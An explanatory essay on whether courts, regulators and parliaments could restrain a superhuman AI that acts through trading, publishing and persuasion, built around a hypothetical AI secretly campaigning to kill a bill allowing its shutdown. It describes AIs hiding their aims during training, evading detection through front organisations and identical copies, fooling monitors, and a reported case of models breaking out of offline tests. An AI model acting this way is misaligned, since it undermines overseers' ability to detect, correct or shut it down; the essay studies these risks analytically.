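# Whether human institutions can counter a superhuman AI that acts through markets, media and public opinion

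## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Whether human institutions could counter a superhuman AI is a disputed question in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. One version of the question concerns an AI that gets its way by trading, publishing and persuading, rather than by hacking or using weapons. People freely make the choices it steers them towards. Courts, regulators, newspapers and elected governments already try to restrain companies, lobbies and rich individuals that use these methods. It is harder to say whether these institutions could restrain an AI that uses them better than any human.

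The question is conditional because nobody has yet observed an AI system pursuing a long strategy of this kind. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) took the same approach in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They defined superintelligence as general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities, assumed for the sake of argument that it would arrive this century, and asked what public policy would then need.

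### The AI and its channels

In this report, a superhuman AI is one that outperforms the best people at the tasks that bear on the outcome (planning, trading, persuading and finding loopholes), though it may be worse than people at many other things. It is also an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, code or a payment account. It pursues its "own ends", or "wants" something, if its actions steadily push towards an outcome that nobody who built or runs it asked for, whether or not it is conscious.

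An AI acts strategically if it chooses each step based on how it expects others to respond, which can include hiding its aims and waiting. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes Cicero, a program that already does this within a board game. Meta presented it in 2022 to play Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances in private. Cicero predicted what the other players intended, fitted its messages to those predictions, and came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI. However, a parliament doesn't have fixed rules or a clear winner in the way a board game does.

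A channel, such as markets, the media or public opinion, is a route by which an AI affects the world through people's own choices. In markets, an AI can earn money, pay people with it, and move prices that firms and ministers use to make decisions. Through the media, meaning newspapers, broadcasters and online platforms, it can affect which facts and arguments reach a wide public. Public opinion is what voters believe and want, and an AI can influence it directly by talking with individuals. The channels also affect one another. For example, an AI could spend trading profits on articles that shift public opinion, and that shift could move the share prices of firms that a new law would hurt.

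None of this gives an AI precise control over how the public responds. Burtell and Woodside note that Upton Sinclair wrote his novel *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but the public demanded food safety standards instead. A superhuman persuader would presumably misjudge its audience less often than Sinclair did, but it would still be acting through people with concerns of their own.

### A bill that an AI wants dropped

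Suppose a parliament will vote in a year on a bill that would let inspectors switch off any AI system whose operators cannot explain what it is doing. A mid-sized company runs one such system for investment research. The system acts to get the bill dropped, though nobody at the company has asked for this or knows about it. It can earn money, publish, and talk to as many voters as will talk to it, but it does not break into anything or threaten anyone.

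For some months the AI only trades, and it trades well. It then uses a consultancy to put part of the profit into a policy institute whose economists sincerely dislike the bill. It sells technology shares on days when the bill clears a committee, and newspapers report that investors are nervous. It sends a journalist a real drafting error in clause 14. It talks with voters in close districts about jobs, which the bill may in fact hurt. In the eleventh month the party leaders look at their polling and let the bill lapse. Everyone involved has a reason for what they did, and most of the reasons are decent.

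The case has an honest and a dishonest version. In the honest version, the AI publishes only true (if one-sided) material and admits to being an AI when asked. In the dishonest version, it invents experts, poses as a crowd of worried citizens and trades to create a false impression of demand. Institutions have rules against much of the dishonest version, but it is much less clear what they could object to in the honest one, other than that an AI is behind it.

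### Questions that resemble this one

An AI that broke into the parliament's servers, or cut the power on the day of the vote, would bypass people's choices. That would be an intrusion, which is clearly illegal, and the remedy would be largely technical. The 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was mainly of this kind.

The question concerns a strategy that comes from the AI itself and would continue if any one human helper were removed. This differs from people using AI for their own ends. If the company's directors had told the system to defeat the bill, the AI would be their instrument, however capable, and the courts would have defendants with a motive, assets and a fear of prison. The boundary is less clear in practice, because an AI with money can hire people and because directors may prefer not to know why their trading system has started trying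 to influence politics.

Finally, people might lose influence over their affairs without any person or machine planning it, which some writers call gradual disempowerment. This is part of Burtell and Woodside's subject. They define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. They deliberately leave out intent, since a chatbot can change minds when neither its designers nor, as far as anyone can tell, the system itself was trying to. They warn that enough persuasive systems could contribute to a loss of human control over the future. An institution facing this kind of drift has no opponent to find, whereas in the case of the bill it has one that can react to the search.

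### Countering as a chain

An institution, in the sense that matters here, is a lasting body or set of rules that can constrain others. To counter the AI, institutions between them have to do five things before the harm is irreversible:

1. Detect: somebody notices that the institute, the share sales and the conversations with voters amount to a campaign.
2. Attribute: somebody establishes which system is behind it, and which people or companies are behind the system.
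3. Decide: a body with the authority to act settles on a response, knowing that it might be wrong.
4. Carry out: officials freeze the account, shut the system down or tell the voters what happened.
5. Sustain: they keep this up while the company appeals, public interest fades and the AI, if it is still running somewhere, tries another way.

A failure at any one of these five steps defeats the whole effort. A market regulator may see odd trades but trace them only as far as a shell company. A parliamentary committee may have all the facts and still split along party lines. A court may grant an order that lapses three months later. Doing well at the other steps does not make up for such a failure, because the chance of completing all five can never exceed the chance of completing the one most likely to fail.

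A chain of five steps can fail more often than it succeeds, even if no single step is especially weak. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For the whole chain to succeed 80% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 96% of the time. The 80% figure for each step is illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates against a superhuman AI.

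The assumption that the steps are independent is also doubtful, and the true figure could be higher or lower than 33%. It is higher when successes cluster. A scandal that exposes the campaign also makes ministers readier to act on it, and a well-staffed regulator is probably good at several steps at once. The figure could be lower because the AI needs to defeat only one step, so it can look for the weakest one in each case and leave the others alone. The worst pattern for the defenders is for failures to fall on a different step each time. If we know only that each step works in 80% of cases, the chance that all five work could be anywhere from 0%, if the failures never coincide, to 80%, if they always do. The chance can be as low as 0% because each step fails in a fifth of cases, and five fifths that don't overlap cover every case.

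The odds also depend on how many institutions respond and how many attempts the AI gets. If two institutions each have a 33% chance of success and fail independently, there is a 55% chance that at least one succeeds. The AI may get more than one attempt if the response stops a campaign but not the system. Parliament can bring back a lapsed bill the next year, so the lapse is an irreversible harm only if the AI has used that year to make the next attempt to pass the bill hopeless.

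### How far ahead the AI is

"Superhuman" covers a wide span, and the links break at different points along it.

The first case is an AI that is somewhat better than human experts. It trades better than the best trader and writes better than the best campaign strategist, but a large institution can pool hundreds of specialists, compel people to hand over documents, and take its time. Its investigators can read a suspect's bank records without being better traders than the suspect.

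An AI that is better than any organisation would out-plan a whole ministry, bank or newsroom, with all its staff and software. People could still follow its moves if somebody explained them, much as an amateur can follow a grandmaster's game with notes, but the explanation would have to come in time. At this level, institutions would mostly be left with their powers, such as a judge's power to freeze an account, which they can use without matching the AI's ability.

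A more extreme case is an AI that people cannot follow at all. Investigators might have a complete record of its actions and still be unable to tell what any of them were for. Detection and attribution would then require other AI systems to interpret the record, and some reason to trust those systems. A judge's power to freeze accounts would be of little use if nobody could tell which accounts to freeze.

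Many disagreements about institutions are actually about which of these AIs is coming. One person says that the market regulator would catch the AI in the bill case because every trade leaves a record. Another answers that the regulator would learn nothing from the records. Both may be right, the first about an AI slightly better than experts and the second about an AI beyond human understanding. The public argument of late 2026 divides in the same way. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, expects that systems produced by a cycle of AI improving AI could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". A securities regulator would hardly matter against such an AI. The critics in the same article also take AI risk seriously and accept that AI may surpass people in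 many fields, but they doubt the runaway cycle, so for them the regulator matters a good deal.

Forecasters add to the confusion by predicting dates for different milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes an AI that fully automates AI research from one that can do all digital tasks, and complains that people discuss "timelines" without saying which milestone they mean. Knowing that an AI had reached either milestone would not tell us whether it could keep a campaign hidden from a hostile parliament for a year.

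The levels above are a rough ranking and don't measure how far apart the levels are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees of temperature do, so we can't say how large any gain is. A system can also be at different levels in different channels. For example, it might be far better than people at trading but worse at reading a politician.

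### What systems could do in late 2026

The usual measure for long tasks is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that the newest systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The companies' own demonstrations run longer. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic claims that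 its model Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system.

An automatic check can show whether an operating system boots, but AI systems do much worse on tasks that have no such check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models ordinary work from their own research institute, such as graphic design and project planning, and the best two averaged 65% on the marking scheme. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and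 none met the institute's standard for employees.

Figures from inside the AI companies are lower than the benchmarks would suggest. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. In a November post with the same title, OpenAI said its coding agents were speeding up AI research but still performed unevenly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the sceptic Naam used the companies' own data to calculate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The result was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, and about nine at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity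 of AI time horizons*, also reanalysed 228 tasks and found the tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the tenfold jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

These results suggest that current systems would handle some parts of the campaign over the bill much better than others. Profit can be checked, so the trading part looks closest to what they do well. Telling whether a party leader is about to give way takes judgment, the answer arrives months later, and no benchmark tests for it. The AI's plan also consists of steps that depend on one another, and the AI can't undo a mistake the way a coding agent can rerun a failed test, because one clumsy message could expose a campaign that has to stay secret. Today's systems therefore fall well short of the AI in the question, even at the lowest of the three levels, although they already surpass people in some skills (Mother Jones names mathematics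 and parts of theoretical physics).

Observers disagree about how long the shortfall will last. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and Anthropic's staff still used AI mainly as an assistant. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own pace on a similar measure. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of mass deaths or an overthrown government within six months. Mother Jones calls the idea that an overthrow could come so soon an outlier, even among people who fear AI takeover.

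## The argument that institutions would fail, and the precedent of companies and states

Suppose somebody does build an AI like the one in the bill case. The best-known reason for expecting institutions to lose to it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superhuman AI grown with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Three of its chapters tell a story, which Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarises: an AI steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and invents microscopic factories. Nothing in that summary depends on winning over voters. Still, much of the reasoning also applies to an AI that only trades, publishes and persuades, and with some help from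 other writers it yields this argument:

1. The AI has aims that conflict with ours.
2. It can model institutions better than they can model it.
3. It will not act openly until it expects to win.
4. The influence it gains through lawful channels accumulates.
5. Institutions respond too late.

If all five hold, courts and parliaments will have lost the power to stop the AI by the time they try.

### Hidden aims and growing influence

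An AI's aims need not be exotic to conflict with people's. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for having children, yet some humans use contraception or join monasteries. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in its review of their book, retells their example of Mink, a chatbot that is trained to keep users engaged and ends up preferring artificial conversation partners to people. Kraus finds the comparison with evolution loose, because no engineer could pause evolution, check how it was going and change the test. That is a fair objection to the Mink example, but the argument about the bill requires fewer assumptions. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that an AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it is still running. A bill that lets inspectors switch it off would therefore be an obstacle to almost any goal.

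The claim about modelling rests partly on unequal access to information. Statutes, judgments, committee transcripts and a century of newspapers are open to anyone, and a parliament publishes its timetable. A large AI model, by contrast, consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, and Kraus notes that nobody can tell from looking at them how the model will behave. Institutions can't easily close this gap by becoming more secretive, because they owe the public much of their openness.

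MIRI expects a superhuman adversary to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively. Astral Codex Ten explains that an AI could start hiding its preferences during training, because its makers would change it if it revealed them but leave them intact if it said what they like to hear. Even some sceptics accept that an AI would hide its aims. In March 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan replied simply "Agree" to Yudkowsky's premise that an AI with the wrong aims would show no sign of conflict until it was nearly certain of victory.

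But waiting is also risky for an AI. AI companies replace their models often, so an AI that waits may be retired before it acts, and if it wants to influence the bill, it has to act before the vote. An AI in a weak position might have to take its chances early. MIRI itself says that the first AIs to try deceiving their testers are bad at it. MIRI fears that these failed attempts will make observers complacent, though they might also alert institutions to the danger.

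The premise about accumulation appears in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the pessimistic case in order to look for holes in it. In that case, AI systems could take control suddenly, or they could gradually accrue power and resources until they control the future. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had already described two abilities that would help with the gradual route. Social manipulation would let an AI recruit human supporters and persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action. Economic productivity would earn it money to spend on influence, services and hardware. These abilities reinforce each other, since the AI could spend its money on persuasion, and friendly officials could protect the business that earns it.

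Holden Karnofsky raises a similar worry without assuming superhuman ability. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, he supposes that training the first AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do takes about 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware to run more copies. If one copy in 30,000 worked against the bill, the campaign would have a full-time staff of 10,000.

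The figure depends heavily on how much computing it takes to train the model relative to running each copy. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky also assumes for the sake of argument that the copies coordinate against people, and by "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or contain everyone. He expressly leaves out subtle manipulation. His arithmetic makes a huge workforce plausible, but voters have limited time to listen to it, and a campaign's ten-thousandth worker presumably adds less than its tenth.

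An AI would also need time to build a fortune. If it began with $10 million and doubled it every year, it would have about $10 billion after ten years. At 50% a year, it would need seventeen. Either rate would be extraordinary, and returns tend to shrink as a fund grows, because its own purchases push prices against it. An AI that had to win a vote within twelve months would have less to spend, although a policy institute and a few hundred articles don't cost billions.

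MIRI gives two reasons why institutions would respond late. Economies will come to depend on AI services, so shutting them down will cost more every year, and even clear evidence of danger may not create the political will to act. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book assumes a late response too readily. The AI in its story can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus argues that job losses and deepfake scams would probably have alarmed people well before then. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim Kraus says would take a separate book to assess.

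The multiplication that made countering the AI look hard also applies to the argument that nobody could counter it. If each of the five premises independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is again about 33%. One of Caplan's readers gave even odds to each of four premises about dangerous AI, which gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Astral Codex Ten treats this kind of multiplication as a reasonable objection, but says it is hard to get the chance of the full nightmare within ten years below 5 to 10%. The premises also aren't independent. For example, an AI that models people well enough to persuade them is probably good at hiding from them too.

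### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People who doubt the argument often ask how, exactly, an AI would beat a parliament. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a chess analogy in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website. They point out that anyone can predict that they will lose to Stockfish, a leading chess program, even though predicting its moves would require being at least as good at chess as it is. If the analogy holds, our failure to name the AI's plan is no evidence that it lacks one.

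The Elo rating system in chess quantifies this. A player facing an opponent rated D points higher has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal calculates a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, which implies a rating of about 1100. The chess program Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, about 2,450 points higher, so a player rated 1100 would have an expected score against it below one in a million, though titotal warns that such estimates are crude for gaps this wide. Teaming up wouldn't help much. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's grandmasters playing together against the chess program AlphaZero at one move a day. Its author would bet a life's savings that AlphaZero would win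 100 games before the humans won one.

These odds assume that both sides start with the same pieces. Chess players have long evened out unequal games by having the stronger player start without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Stockfish could never win with only its king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. So a large enough head start can make up for any gap in skill.

Institutions start with most of the resources, including the police, the courts, the power to tax and control of the electricity supply. We can't predict that the AI would win until we know what it starts with. A pessimist can answer that an AI in an economy might gain resources by waiting quietly and investing, whereas a chess player can't gain a second queen that way. But this argument depends on accumulation rather than intelligence, and chess offers no evidence about accumulation.

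Chess does support the pessimist on a smaller point. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish scores as winning although a human can see that they are drawn, yet Stockfish still beats every human. An AI could likewise misread a party leader occasionally and still get its way.

### Companies and states as precedent

People already live with organizations more powerful than they are. A large company knows more and plans further ahead than any of its customers, and a state can also tax and imprison people. Neither reliably shares the aims of the people it affects. Even so, courts fine companies and break them up, rivals take their customers, and people vote governments out. If law and competition can constrain companies and states, perhaps they can also constrain an AI.

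A forum post, *We shouldn’t fear superintelligence because it already exists*, applies this reasoning to markets. Markets produce far more than unorganised people could, they keep improving, they are hard to align with the public good, and they are too complex for anyone to know everything that goes into making even a pencil. Humanity has lived with them for centuries, so the post concludes that these four properties can't be enough to make something a threat to humanity's existence. That seems right, but a market has no plan and doesn't hold back while regulators are watching, so the post doesn't address the premise about hiding.

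Caplan prefers the comparison with states. He finds it plausible that some AIs will be dangerously "un-nice", mainly because governments will make them so on purpose, but says this scares him no more than the un-nice governments we already have. This is less reassuring than he seems to intend, given what such governments did in the twentieth century and how hard it was for other states to stop them. One of his readers adds that repressive governments tend to be less clever than others because they suppress information, a handicap that an AI wouldn't share. Caplan is also calm because he doubts that AI could improve very fast. In 2016 he said he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

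Another economist, Robin Hanson, extends the comparison to our own descendants. Hanson (2012) replied to *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon feared machines that surpass us in manufacturing, charisma and strategy, and to which we could offer nothing worth trading for. Hanson replaced "AI" with "descendants" in their text and found that it still made sense. He argued that older generations have always had to live alongside more powerful successors with different values, and that faster change makes the conflict sharper. He was also wary of the global control needed to stop every team from building an AI with unapproved values.

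In his reply, Hanson makes being outclassed look normal, but he doesn't address whether law or competition would restrain the newcomers. The forum post that reproduces his reply includes the objection that we could also call a computer virus our child without learning anything about how to treat it. A reader adds that younger generations have rarely had both the ability and the wish to exterminate their elders.

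Relying on the precedent requires a reason why ability doesn't turn into control by itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer one in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of without drastic policy. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. An AI gets power when somebody gives it an account, a budget or permission to act. Firms usually want to see an AI do well on small jobs before they give it large ones, so bad behaviour should show up while little is at stake. Kraus draws the same distinction, and adds that every obstacle in Yudkowsky and Soares's story is also a place where better security could have stopped the AI.

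In the bill case, however, the company gave its AI an account and a budget because the AI traded well. Trials of this kind select for performance. They catch an AI that is clumsy or acts too early, but an AI that behaves until it has what it needs will pass them all. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a controllable tool. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore requires both slow adoption and some way for the people who grant access to check the system's goals.

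### What companies have that an AI would lack

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says that they are, but "only in a limited sense". Bostrom distinguished minds that are much faster than ours, minds that are better in quality, and large numbers of minds working together. Corporations come closest to the third. A company with 100,000 employees can do things that no individual could, but at least one person has understood each of its plans, and a judge with the documents and enough time can follow them. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* quotes a similar remark from Muehlhauser, that an organisation better than even the median human at everything humans do would be weird. The precedent therefore applies best to an AI somewhat better than human experts, because nobody has ever had to regulate a company whose plans were beyond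 human understanding.

A company's employees can also expose it. Suppose 100 employees know a damaging secret, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one reveals it within the year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and within ten years it is close to certain. Prosecutors can raise these odds by threatening a director with prison and offering the accountant immunity. But copies of a single AI would probably all make the same choice, so a thousand of them might keep a secret as well as one. (If one copy would confess, the rest probably would too, and an investigator would need to find only one.) The AI's human helpers can't reveal the secret either, because they don't know it. The economists at the policy institute, for example, sincerely dislike the bill.

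An AI would also differ from a company in speed. A company has to hold meetings to change its strategy, and regulators are used to that pace. An AI could change its whole strategy within an hour.

Competition may carry over better. Kraus expects that by the time a full superintelligence exists, there could be billions of highly competent AI agents, many of which might resist any single system's attempt to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agents might collude with one another and leave people out, and Karnofsky agrees that a balance of power among AIs doesn't help if they share aims that people don't. Companies collude too, and competition authorities break up their cartels by promising leniency to the first member that confesses, which works because each member fears that another will confess first. It is an open question whether AI systems from different companies would distrust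 one another in this way, but copies of the same system probably wouldn't.

### Tobacco, from 1950 to 2009

Companies have avoided restraint for decades even though their employees could have revealed what they were doing. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, published studies that linked smoking with lung cancer. The heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, and the following month they ran a "Frank Statement" in newspapers across the country that disputed the evidence and promised to pay for research. For decades afterwards the industry paid for scientists, advertising and lobbyists to make the link seem unsettled.

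The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television from 1971. As late as April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

Insiders did much to undermine that position. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents, which reached the press in 1994. In one from 1963, the company's general counsel called nicotine addictive. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, went on national television in 1996. State governments had begun to sue in 1994, and 46 of them settled with the largest companies in November 1998 for about $206 billion over 25 years.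 In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco only in 2009, 59 years after the first of these studies.

The history of tobacco gives both optimists and pessimists some support. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and under 12% in 2022, so institutions did get the better of an industry much richer than the doctors who opposed it. But executives of ordinary talent delayed that outcome for decades, largely through markets, media and public opinion, and the case against them might have taken even longer without a paralegal and a research director. Tobacco is an extreme example of delay. The makers of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, faced an international treaty 13 years after scientists raised the alarm in 1974.

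But the tobacco companies mostly wanted to keep selling cigarettes. They used their extra decades to make money, and courts could still act against them at the end. If an AI spent that long making itself harder to stop, courts might no longer be able to act against it.

### Whether a regulator must understand what it restrains

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, published a theorem titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They considered a regulator that sees the state of a system and picks a response, and they called it good if it keeps the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state. "Model" here means only this matching of responses to states. A thermostat that turns the heating on below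 19 degrees has such a model, though it contains no theory of heat. Despite its title, the theorem therefore doesn't prove that people can't regulate an AI they can't model in the usual sense.

The theorem does point to a real difficulty, because a regulator can treat two situations differently only if it can tell them apart. If the AI's campaign looks the same to the regulator as an honest surge of opposition to the bill, the regulator must either leave both alone or suppress both, and a democracy can't suppress honest opposition.

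Ashby's earlier law of requisite variety, from 1956, supports the view that institutions could succeed. Suppose the AI has 1,000 possible moves and the regulator has 50 possible responses, and that for any one response, different moves lead to different results. Even if the regulator chooses perfectly, at least 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 results remain possible, so it can't guarantee the one it wants. It could try to invent 950 more responses, or it could take moves away from the AI, for example with a rule that no AI may hold an account without a named human owner. If only 50 moves were left, the regulator might in principle hold the result to one. It could write such a rule without knowing how the AI thinks.

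Rost (2026) is more pessimistic about understanding. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that theories of government implicitly assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. The paper is about an AI that people have given authority, the reverse of the bill case, but its point about monitoring applies to both. A legislature can safely delegate to a central bank because it can watch the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. When the agent understands its overseers far better than they understand it, the agent may be the one monitoring them.

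Rost adds that checks which work independently when the gap in ability is small start to fail together when it is large, because they all rely on the same capacity for oversight. If experts can't interpret the AI's conduct, an audit, a lawsuit and an election all fail to catch it. But better institutional design looks able to fix one of the failures Rost finds, the problem of limiting an AI's scope. That fits the idea of restraining an AI by limiting what it can touch.

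In a comment, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI makes a related point about fusion reactors. The plasma in a reactor is too chaotic to predict for long, but fast control systems still hold it in place. The reader concludes that speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention can substitute for one another. Institutions are slow, and they would predict badly against a superhuman AI, so they would have to rely on powerful interventions.

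Limiting what an AI can do costs money. MIRI notes that an AI buried deep underground with no network connection would be useless. People build these systems to have large effects, so they give them access. An investment AI with no account earns nothing, and a firm that limits its AI tightly may lose business to one that doesn't. Kraus suggests a cheaper restraint, in which fast, simple language models continuously scan a stronger AI's memory, emails and posts for signs of malice. This would help a regulator tell an AI's campaign from honest opposition, provided the AI can't write in a way that the monitors misclassify.

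### Which premise each side has to defend

The pessimist has to show that an AI can gather influence while staying hidden, but not that its aims conflict sharply with human aims or that it is beyond human understanding. An AI needs money or allies to move a vote, and conspicuous wealth attracts rivals and investigators. The bill case offers a way around this problem, because the AI spreads influence among people who sincerely hold views it finds useful. But the influence then belongs to those people. Economists who dislike this bill may well support the next one, much as Sinclair's readers wanted safer meat but not socialism. Influence of this kind may not accumulate as money does.

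For the optimist to be right, limits on money, access and computing must constrain the AI before it has gained enough influence to loosen them, and somebody must keep them in place when there is something to gain by relaxing them. The record of companies supports this only in part, because restraining them has so often depended on insiders who talked. With an AI, that information would have to come from another source, such as compulsory logs of everything an AI agent does with money, and parliament would have to require the logs before the AI's campaign began.

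## Whether an AI would have reason to obey the law, and whom courts could reach

Rules about accounts, logs and named owners restrain an AI only if somebody has a reason to obey them. The AI itself would have a reason if breaking a rule meant losing something that matters for its aims. Otherwise, the people around the AI need a reason to obey, and a court must be able to reach them.

### What a penalty could mean to software

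In 1968 the economist Gary Becker treated criminals as people who weigh costs against benefits. On this view an offence pays if its gain, G, exceeds the probability of punishment, p, times the size of the penalty, F. The law therefore deters the offence when

G < p × F.

Suppose that rigging a share price would earn $100 million and that the chance of punishment is 20%. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed 100 ÷ 0.2 = $500 million. If the chance is only 5%, it has to exceed $2 billion. A small company can't pay that much. If it owns $50 million and a court takes that as well as the gain, it loses $150 million, which at a 20% chance is an expected loss of only $30 million. For human offenders, the law makes up some of the difference with prison, which people fear even if they own nothing.

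The probability of detection could be low for AI agents. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a legal analysis, describes how Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to run offline. Two of the three hadn't noticed until Anthropic reviewed its own records.

It is harder to say what F would be. A fine hurts an AI only if it needs the money. Shutdown looks more like a real penalty, since an AI that isn't running can't pursue its aims, but a copy elsewhere might still pursue them. The AI's makers may also switch it off however well it behaves. If there is a 90% chance that they will replace it within a year regardless, the threat of certain shutdown takes away only the remaining 10% chance of survival. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* takes the extreme case, in which an AI already expects people to shut it down if they can,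 so threatening it with further punishment adds nothing.

The legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that sanctions, whatever their size, neither motivate autonomous AI nor work on it. He calls its conduct "a-legal", meaning neither legal nor illegal, because the system isn't a legal person and has no intention that a court could recognise. The claim about motivation seems too broad. The AI in the bill case spends a year on its campaign because inspectors might switch it off, so at least one thing a state can do matters to it. But it responds by getting rid of the threat, which is not the response Becker's formula is meant to produce.

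### Why an AI might respect property without being threatened

Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about an AI's values and more about whether it lives under the same law as they do. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares a future among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care mostly about whether the locals will respect their property, and much less about the locals' tastes. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest savings today could keep many of our descendants alive if property rights are still secure when they need the money.

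That proviso is the difficult part, and *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson's response to the philosopher David Chalmers, gives a reason to believe it. Our successors would rely on contracts among themselves, so they would have to fear that breaking their old contracts with us would cause contracts in general to start to break down.

A made-up example shows how AI systems could have reason to respect human property even if they are not kind. Ten AI systems hold 100 units of wealth each, and humanity holds 50. If the ten seize humanity's property and share it equally, each gains 5. But each then belongs to a group that has plundered its weakest members once and might do so again. If the seizure raises a system's risk of losing its own 100 units by more than five percentage points, that system loses on average by joining. The plotters would also have to find one another, and anyone they approached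 could report them to the rest.

It depends on no AI being stronger than all the others combined, since such an AI would need no allies. It also requires that the line between people and AIs not be too obvious. If all ten systems regard a raid on humans as a special case, the raid sets no precedent for raids on AIs, so it adds almost no risk and each system keeps its 5 units. Hanson seems to have had something like this in mind in 2010, when he advised making the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent and having everyone use the same institutions to keep the peace.

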